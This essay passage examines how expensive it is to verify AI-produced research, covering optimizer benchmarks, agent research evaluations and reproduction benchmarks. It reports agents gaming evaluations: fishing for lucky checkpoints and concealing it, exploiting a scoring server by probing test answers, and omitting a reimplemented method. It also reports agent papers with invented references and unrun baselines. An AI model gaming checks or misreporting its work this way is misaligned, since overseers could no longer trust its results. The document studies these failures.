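AdamW has been the standard optimizer for training language models for nearly a decade. It gives every parameter its own step size, based on that parameter's recent gradients, which indicate how to adjust it. Many papers have proposed replacements and reported speedups of 1.4x to 2x. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that the baselines were weak. Several of these papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3 (2020). For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore show a 2x speedup over this baseline without being any better than AdamW with a well-chosen learning rate.

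The researchers then tuned AdamW and ten rivals in the same way at six combinations of model size and amount of training data. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss on unseen text by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. For larger models they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale, four for AdamW and one for Muon.

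The speedup is how many times as much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as the other optimizer. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. The best optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately.

A fair comparison required tuning each optimizer separately. The best weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over a weaker optimizer. Stopping runs early was also unreliable, because the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed near the end of training.

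Careful tuning can still go wrong if the code has a flaw. According to Wen, Hall and colleagues, the paper that introduced the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate using software that did not fully shuffle the training data. This made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. With shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

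Another group ran a similar benchmark at about the same time and got a different ranking. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, or $90,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. That is about 260 models and $8,000 for each of the 11 optimizers. On models with 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, which adjust each parameter separately, as AdamW does.

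Wen, Hall and colleagues think most of the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with batches of up to about 130,000 tokens, while Wen's group used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and MARS and AdEMAMix are good at averaging out the noise. The groups had different hardware, which affects what batch size makes sense. Wen's group also tried higher learning rates and tuned Muon's learning rate for the embedding layers separately.

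Both groups did far more tuning than is typical for a paper, and they still disagree about which optimizer is best. They agree that much of the apparent progress disappears against a good baseline, a conclusion that is better supported than either ranking.

### Equal data or equal time

A comparison also has to specify which resource the two methods get in equal amounts, such as tokens or training time. Muon does extra matrix arithmetic at every step, so a model trained with it may learn more from each token but process fewer tokens per hour. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image tasks. The researchers tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each task, then ran the best one on five seeds.

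With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, Muon was still about 20% better on images, but AdamW was 3% to 7% better on language. Muon processed less than half as much data per second as AdamW. Its update step took 56% to 70% of training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW.

These timings come from a basic implementation on one GPU, with models of at most 34 million parameters. Other researchers have measured a much smaller slowdown at 8 billion parameters, and Wen, Hall and colleagues cite work that got the overhead below 10%. A faster kernel could reverse the equal-time result on language without changing the method, so an old comparison may need repeating when the software improves.

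Akhtar and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a researcher could try only a few of the 23 settings, chosen at random. With one try, Muon's expected result was 13.7% worse than its best, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With ten tries, the figures were 0.7% and 0.1%. A researcher with few tries would therefore underrate Muon more than AdamW, even if both methods got the same number.

Akhtar's group limited the compute spent on tuning by making each trial run a fifth of the full length. Tuning the two optimizers on four tasks took 184 short runs, which used about as much compute as 37 full ones. The final comparison took another 40 full runs. Full-length trials would have brought the total to 224 full runs, so the short trials cut the total compute by about two thirds. But Wen, Hall and colleagues' crossing curves are a reason to distrust short trials, because the setting that looks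 best after a fifth of the training may not be the best at the end.

### Whether the gain holds at scale

Wen, Hall and colleagues used a fitted formula to extend their results to 7 billion parameters, and it predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia have since compared the optimizers in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, using models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active for any one token. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW.

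This is strong evidence against the idea that Muon's advantage disappears in large models, but it doesn't directly test the formula's prediction. Nvidia's batches contained at least 25 million tokens, compared with about half a million in Wen, Hall and colleagues' example of a tuned AdamW recipe, and Nvidia's researchers argue that AdamW struggles with very large batches. The gains on finished models were uneven. The largest model had a higher average with Muon than with AdamW on coding tests (63.5% compared with 59.0%) but a lower one on mathematics (80.8% compared with 84.0%).

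Nvidia's researchers set learning rates with a rule that makes each optimizer change the parameters by about the same amount per step, partly to avoid the computing needed to tune every optimizer separately at full size. Their biggest runs took about 5 × 10²² arithmetic operations each. If an H100 manages 400 trillion useful operations per second, one run takes about 35,000 GPU-hours and costs about $104,000, so trying 60 settings for one optimizer would cost over $6 million. The rule avoids that cost, but it assumes that a good learning rate for one optimizer implies a good one for another. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that this assumption often fails when researchers copy settings unchanged, though a rule that adjusts for the size of the updates should do better.

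Nvidia's work also includes a problem that looked harmless in a small test. The standard version of SOAP updates part of its internal state only every ten steps or so, and leaves out the newest gradient when it does. In a model with 621 million parameters, this made the loss oscillate early in training, but the oscillations died down and the model trained successfully, so its final loss gave no reason to expect trouble at a larger scale. At 8 billion parameters, the same flaw made training diverge. Khona and colleagues fixed it by updating at every step and including the current gradient.

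### Epoch AI's test of AI researchers

When AI agents invent the methods, someone still has to do all these checks, and may have to do them more carefully. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published InnovationEval, a test of whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agent had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the test.

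The hidden human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets a score for each attempt, which gives little information about what went wrong. Many tasks also produce text that explains the failure, such as the error message from a crashed program. SDPO turns this text into a detailed training signal, using the current model as its own teacher.

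Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each try to beat a strong existing baseline with a new technique for training a model further after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $9,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, and no internet access.

Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar elapsed times, the part that counted achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement, and the figure for it is 2% in Owen's full report (2026), which has the same title.

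The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both agents described their new mechanisms in detail, although these had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Epoch AI's researchers therefore had to check every result themselves.

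By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had been released, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which suggests that the agents had trouble implementing a good idea, not just finding one.

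These percentages come from one task and a handful of attempts, so they could be quite different for another paper. SDPO is also a published success, and the comparison leaves out the human projects that failed. The dishonest write-ups are more worrying than the low scores, because better models may score higher without their write-ups being any easier to trust.

A hidden method also works as a test only until models train on the paper, because after that nobody can tell whether they could have invented the method. In the formula V = v + C/n, the building cost C is therefore spread over only the few models released before the paper entered the training data, and each new generation needs a new test.

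### Anthropic's weak-to-strong project

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 had a much more impressive headline result. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in AI safety research. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and researchers study this by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Many of those answers are wrong, and the goal is for the strong model to outperform the weak one.

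Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured success in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* as the "performance gap recovered". A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and a student as good as one trained on correct answers scores 1. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

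Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat replies, where the model predicts which of two replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing their own ideas, running experiments and sharing findings and code. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and language model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

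The agents could make this many attempts because testing each one took little time and compute. Both models were small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. An agent could then send its predictions to a server for scoring as often as it liked.

Agents could check their scores on the test data as often as they liked, so the test data in effect became part of the search. Some agents trained on many seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in score. On a mathematics dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They caught and disqualified such entries, but found that limiting submissions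 helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten in hundreds of hours.

The human baseline has the same weakness as the AdamW baselines. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days makes 112 hours, or $11,200 at $100 an hour, so the two efforts differed less in cost than in the number of ideas they could try. The agents could invent methods, while the humans tuned four existing ones. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.23 and 0.97, but part of it probably comes from the agents having searched much more.

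A method that really helps with weak-to-strong supervision should also work on other data and larger models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a test of two of the agents' best methods on new datasets, with new hyperparameters allowed but no changes to the methods. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score is about half the original score but still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code, because it relies on what the strong model already knows, which was much less useful there.

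The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, and the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the test used the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original search. The trial therefore doesn't show that the 0.97 method fails on large models. The tested method needs the large model's own judgements, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they extracted these poorly and say they tried only one simple way of doing it. Finding out whether the method or its adaptation caused the weak result would take more trials on the production system.

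Anthropic's next project of this kind included harder tests from the start. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, and Anthropic then tested the best methods on benchmarks that the agents had not seen. The methods still worked on these benchmarks, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those used in the search. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Opus 4.8, a much larger model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

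Searching on the large model avoids having to check whether a small-model result will transfer. This was practical here because the winning solution used only about 2,000 training examples. The same approach would take far too much compute for an optimizer, which has to be tested over a whole training run. Even in this project, the scores came from a limited set of benchmarks, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

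### Comparing the checking ratios

The 97% and 15% figures are hard to compare because the first is a share of the gap between a weak teacher and a perfect one, and the second is a share of the gain from a particular human invention. The costs are easier to compare, though neither study reports enough figures to calculate r.

In Epoch AI's test, G was about $9,000 per agent in GPU time, plus an unstated amount for language model use. The check was mainly researchers reviewing the submissions, and Owen and Bye don't say how long that took. If it took three working days per agent, at $100 an hour, V would be $2,400 and r about 0.27. Measured in human attention instead of money, r would be much higher, since an agent that works alone needs little more than its instructions. If the instructions took an hour to write, r would be 24.

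For the weak-to-strong project, r depends on which check is included. The $18,000 cost of the search already includes the cheap score. If each agent kept one $3-an-hour GPU busy throughout, the experiments cost about $2,400 and the language model the other $15,600, so r for the cheap score would be about 0.15. The tests on new datasets were probably cheap too. Fifty tuning runs for each of the two methods on each of the two datasets would take at most 400 GPU-hours and cost at most $1,200, about 7% of the cost of the search.

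Anthropic has not published the cost of the trial on Sonnet 4 or the time its staff spent on it. The work of building the datasets is also unaccounted for, and the researchers say it took substantial effort because they wanted the datasets to be hard to cheat on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than it would have taken them to come up with the ideas. But this compares checking with human generation, and the agents had already greatly reduced the human time needed for generation.

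The largest unknown is how often a method that wins on a small model also works on a large one. Suppose one search in five produces a method that does. Each method that works at scale would then cost $90,000 for searching plus the cost of five production trials, by the formula (G + V)/p. If a trial costs $100,000, the total is $590,000, and making the agents' search free would save only 15% of it.

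## Writing a research paper on an open question

A new training method may be expensive to check, but researchers agree that a lower loss or a higher score counts as success. Many research papers answer questions that have no such measure. Someone who checks one of these papers has to judge whether the question matters, whether the evidence answers it and whether the answer is new.

To tell whether a result is new, the checker has to know the literature well enough to recognise the same idea under another name. To tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion, the checker usually has to rebuild the argument, think of other explanations for the results and see whether the experiments rule them out. Whether the question matters depends on what other researchers do with the answer, which may not be clear for years. Rerunning the code confirms that the numbers are real, but it doesn't settle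 any of these points.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a new way of doing research, in which a researcher gives directions in plain language and AI agents search the literature, write the code, analyse the data and draft the paper. It lists "verification asymmetry", the mismatch between the effort of producing work and the effort of checking it, among eight technical limitations of this approach. Agents do all or part of six of the nine jobs into which Feng and Liu divide research, while the human still has the ideas, controls the quality and is responsible for the result. The name comes from vibe coding, in which programmers accept AI-written code without reading it. Feng and Liu think researchers can't do the same, because a wrong research claim can mislead a whole field, while a buggy prototype wastes only an afternoon.

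### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents do research whose results can't be scored automatically. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

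One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when TabPFN becomes less accurate on new data and stays silent when the data changes in harmless ways. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new data.

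Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in language model credit, GPUs for experiments and full web access. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

The agents did all the engineering. They wrote long literature reviews, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied a script that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They found no hidden or invented results in the final papers, an improvement on the misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's test. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

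The authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Rerunning the code would probably have confirmed the numbers in both papers, so the authors' objections show what else a checker has to do.

In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, knew from experience that these signals fail, so he could accept the results while rejecting the conclusion. The paper also recommended a different test, but described it one way in the main text and another way in an appendix. Nguyen found that one version repeated a method from an earlier paper and the other was part of a method from a second paper, so neither was new. Spotting this requires knowing both earlier papers but no computing.

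David Africa, reviewing the persona paper, found a problem with its measurements. The agent fine-tuned models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. The count could rise because the model had picked up the vocabulary, even if its persona had not changed in any deeper way. Running more seeds would make the count more precise, but it would not resolve whether the persona had changed.

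### How the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring problems:

1. Poor judgement about what a good paper requires. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that they had written by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as important findings. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
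2. Uncreative responses to criticism. The agents asked AI reviewers for feedback, and these raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
3. Failure to start again. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different one.
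4. Poor awareness of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their language model budget, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another negative review.
5. Forgetting instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. Only one agent used the paid review that the team had given to each.

Team members disagree about whether the second problem comes from a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. This makes the failures hard to fix, because the two causes would need different remedies.

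Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. But the AI reviewers, which had no such stake, also mostly recommended rejection. The team also published the full expert reviews.

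### What the expert judgement cost

Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed an expert on its exact question who could spend days on the review. The TabPFN agent used about $1,230 of its credit. If the review took two working days at $100 an hour, the cost of checking (V) was $1,600, and the ratio of checking cost to production cost (r) was about 1.3, leaving out GPU time. If a person had spent 500 hours on the same paper at the same rate, the review would have taken the same work, but the production cost (G) would have been $50,000 and r about 0.03.

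Finding out why the agents failed took much longer. In a summary of the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team reports spending over a hundred hours on the logs. Split evenly between the two papers, that time would cost at least $5,000 per paper and raise r above 5. Someone who only wants to accept or reject the paper can skip this step, but it is necessary for improving later work.

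The figure of two days also leaves out the months the reviewers had already spent answering the same question, which taught them which approaches fail and which earlier papers matter. Those months are part of C, the cost of building the check, but the reviewers had spent them for their own reasons. No such reviewer exists for a question that nobody has answered, so the checker has to rely on general knowledge of the field or redo much of the research.

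Ordinary peer review takes a few hours per reviewer, but it is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Low generation costs make this worse, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 5% chance of getting in, 20 weak papers have a 64% chance of at least one acceptance. This makes the published record of AI-written papers hard to interpret. In one of the more open trials, the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop and disclosed that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

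### What the code and logs reveal

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied more papers, with less expert attention for each. Its system, ResearchArena, gives an agent a computer science topic and brief guidelines, then leaves it to find an idea, run experiments and write the paper. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, 117 in total. The run cost about $1,000, or $9 per paper.

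The researchers first evaluated the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript and scores it on the 0–10 scale of ICLR, another leading conference. Papers by Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45, and human submissions to ICLR 2025 averaged 5.42 with the same reviewer. By this measure, Claude Code's papers, which cost $9 each, were as good as typical human submissions.

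AI reviewers that could also look at the code and logs gave lower scores. Two of the researchers then examined every paper together with its code, results and reviews:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
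| Papers with invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments for their claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Some papers reported results for baselines the agent never ran. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

Codex, which used GPT-5.4, rarely reported anything false. It mostly wrote cautious pilot studies with about six planned experiments each, while Kimi Code planned about 13 per paper and often didn't run them all. A modest, accurate paper is easier to check but may say too little to be worth publishing. The AI reviewers gave credit for honest negative results, but Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not have.

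When Codex repeated the GPU-based topics on faster H100s, its average score from the reviewers with access to the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at telling good human papers from bad ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 ICLR submissions, it favoured accepting 76% of those the conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected. If 32 of every 100 submissions deserve acceptance, which is about ICLR's acceptance rate, this reviewer would pass 24 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68, so only 41% of the papers it passed would be good. If only 5 in 100 deserved acceptance, which may be closer to the truth for papers written by agents, that share would fall to 7%. Human decisions are noisy too, so some of these disagreements may be the conference's mistakes.

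Kirgis's agents had access to the same reviewer. It recommended accepting early drafts while the agents' other AI reviewers were far more negative, and both agents gave the favourable review too much weight.

The researchers checked only what they could verify objectively, such as whether a reported number matched the results file and whether a cited paper existed. They left novelty to the AI reviewers because they considered it subjective. If the two researchers each spent half an hour on a paper, V was $100 even for this limited audit, and r was about 11. A judgement of whether each paper was new and important, of the kind Nguyen and Africa made, would have added days.

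### METR's hard-to-score tasks

METR's measurements show the same divide between work with and without a score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results as of 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models are still improving exponentially on work with checkable answers. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year.

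The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. To score a design, a researcher has to think through whether it measures the right ability and is hard to cheat on. The staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

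Collecting expert judgements once and reusing them can make such work easier to score. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, one of the five tasks used conceptual arguments that already had ratings. Scoring each new model then takes almost no extra work. However, the score only measures agreement with the raters, and any new argument needs a new rating.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) uses published papers in a similar way. The researchers gave AI systems research contexts comparable to those of 152 papers selected for talks at ICLR, then compared the systems' decisions with the authors'. Across 456 attempts, the systems frequently missed the key decisions. This method scales to hundreds of papers because the authors have already done the work. But it measures similarity, so a good decision that the authors didn't make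 counts against the system.

A similarity score also doesn't help when an agent chooses its own question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and turned them into five finished papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard, below main-conference standard, and rated their novelty low. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions, and the ResearchArena results give good reason to think the ratings are too generous.

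### Weak elicitation or too little training

Better software and instructions might improve these agents' work, and Kirgis and colleagues tried several ways to improve it. Their first runs used Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, and the papers were too weak to send to the authors. Turning reasoning on improved the writing and the literature reviews, but the same kinds of failure remained. After the first runs, the team also had Fable 5 rewrite the agents' instructions and software. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems.

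They then gave the TabPFN question to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent found a dataset with real changes in the data, which the first agent had mostly done without. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to test its chosen solution properly. The team again found underpowered experiments and no new contribution.

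Better software can make agents more reliable. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that had 5 problems in an evaluation where other research systems had 11 to 27. But the best evidence that its ideas were good is a rise from 32.84 to 34.69 on a retrieval benchmark, which is a task that has a score. The objection also remains open for stronger models, because Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5 as the researcher. Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Before the experiments, 11 of the 12 colleagues they surveyed thought that better software would or might rescue a failed run.

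Another version of the objection is that AI companies have trained models less on open-ended work. Epoch AI found that recent progress has sped up on three measures, which all mainly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training and computers can check the answers. Progress has not clearly sped up on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, although computers can score it too. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on the benchmark's format, but it has too little data to be sure. If so, the kind of work companies train models on affects progress even when the answers are easy to check.

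Models have had little training on open questions largely because the work is expensive to check. If an expert needed two days to score each attempt in reinforcement learning, scoring 10,000 attempts would take 20,000 working days, or nearly 90 years of one expert's time, and cost $16 million. A large AI company could afford that, but it would struggle to find enough experts on the exact questions. Companies can train on this kind of work at scale only if they find a cheaper check that is still accurate, so more effort alone is unlikely to fix the lack of training.

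Some evidence suggests that the gap is closing. A year ago METR rated models "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, and it now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If the bar is lower than what METR's staff would need for their own work, the new rating is consistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful. But nobody can compare the speed of this progress with the growth in time horizons, because the ratings are verbal and time horizons are measured in hours.

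Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. AI models may also improve more slowly at work inside companies than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could do for its staff grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's results predicted.

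Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models and more papers. New unpublished papers will keep supplying questions, but for each paper they add, they will need to find authors willing to spend days reviewing an agent's attempt at their own question.

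## Using AI models to do the checking

Much of the work of checking a paper takes time but no special judgement, such as installing the right software, running the code and comparing the output with the published numbers. AI agents can now do a lot of this work. How far V can fall depends on this work's share of the checking cost.

### Rerunning a paper from its own code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can rerun published research. It has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets the paper's code, data and README file, but no instructions for running the code. It has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which group has the highest median in a figure.

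The best score at this level was 21% in 2024, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). In December 2025, fifteen months after the benchmark came out, Sayash Kapoor, one of its maintainers, announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that it was solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored 78% with Claude Code, or 95.5% after the maintainers corrected the grading by hand. With other software, the same model scored no more than 42% on the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The winning run cost $87 for 45 papers, or about $2 per paper.

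In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then looked for flaws in the benchmark. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could answer without rerunning the paper's code. In one of those 20, an agent could guess the label of a blue line from the order in which plotting software assigns colours. On the repaired version, the five best agents scored between 97% and 100%. Agents that fixed the paper's original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that gave up on it and wrote their own.

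The same researchers ran a randomized experiment in which five people reproduced results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 sessions hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did everything after the initial setup by itself, so it probably reduced human attention by more than it reduced time. The participants were co-authors of the study, which covered only results that needed less than 45 minutes of computing.

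A more serious limitation of CORE-Bench as a guide to checking is that its tasks come from projects already known to be reproducible, as *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out. A high score shows that an agent can confirm a result that does reproduce, but it is little evidence of whether the agent would notice one that doesn't.

### Rebuilding a paper from its text

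*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. An agent gets the text of a machine learning paper and must write all the code for its experiments without seeing the original code. The benchmark then runs the agent's code on a fresh machine, and an AI grader marks the result.

The 20 papers have rubrics with 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total, or about 416 per paper. One item, for example, asks whether removing a particular component lowers the average score in every setup. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. An AI grader using OpenAI's o3-mini graded an attempt for $66 and scored 0.83 on F1 (which penalizes both wrong passes and wrong fails) against human grades. A grader using the larger o1 model cost $830 and scored 0.84.

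The best agent in PaperBench's main test scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a machine learning PhD scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, now lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a score reported by the model's developer, Moonshot AI. That is well above the human score, but the human score covers only three papers. PaperBench also has an easier version that grades only the code, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

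Agents can also earn high partial scores while completing few replications, and an incomplete replication is of little use for checking whether a claim is true. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, tested ten agent setups, including ones with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, on 93 tasks from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The highest average score was 59%, but the best agent fully reproduced only 13 tasks, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent.

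Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, measured how much the authors' materials help. They chose one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and gave agents a GPU budget for reproducing it:

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent trains the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent writes it | 15% |

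These rates are far below the CORE-Bench scores, partly because nobody had selected the papers for being easy to run. The four models tested also did not include the leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so compute wasn't the obstacle. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code.

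An unreliable agent is much better at confirming claims than at refuting them. Suppose 80 of 100 papers are correct, and an agent reproduces 41% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. It fails to reproduce 47 correct papers and 20 wrong ones, so a failure raises the chance that a paper is wrong only from 20% to 30%. If the agent reproduced 97% of the correct papers, a failure would raise that chance to 89%.

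### What a replication by an agent costs

These benchmarks give rough prices for a partial replication (here, rerunning one result) and a full one by an agent. The table values human time at $100 an hour and GPU time at $3 an hour:

| | Rerun from the authors' code | Rebuild from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | $2 | $400 |
| GPU time | Up to $2 | Up to $36 |
| Judging the result | $25 (15 minutes of reading) | $66 (AI grader) |
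| Total | About $29 | About $500 |
| The same work by a person | Up to $300 | About $6,800 |

The human figure for rebuilding assumes 48 hours of work and 20 hours of grading. The $400 is PaperBench's estimate for a 12-hour run with o1, which earned only about 24% of the marks, so the $500 pays for an attempt that is unlikely to give a reliable answer. The $500 also excludes the cost of writing the rubric, which would be $8,000, or 16 times as much, if it took one person two weeks.

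For a paper that took a person 500 hours, or $50,000, r is about 0.0006 for the rerun and 0.01 for the rebuild. For one of the $9 papers that agents wrote in the ResearchArena study, r is about 3 for the rerun and 56 for the rebuild.

The full replication here is cheap partly because the experiments are small. The scripts that PaperBench's agents wrote ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. Repeating the earlier example's ablation on 1.2-billion-parameter models would require $6,912 of compute, in addition to the cost of running the agent.

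### The claim, the artefact and the verdict

A successful rerun can still leave the paper's claim unchecked. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) explain why by dividing every check into three parts. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what the computer runs, such as a script, a simulation or a formal proof. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

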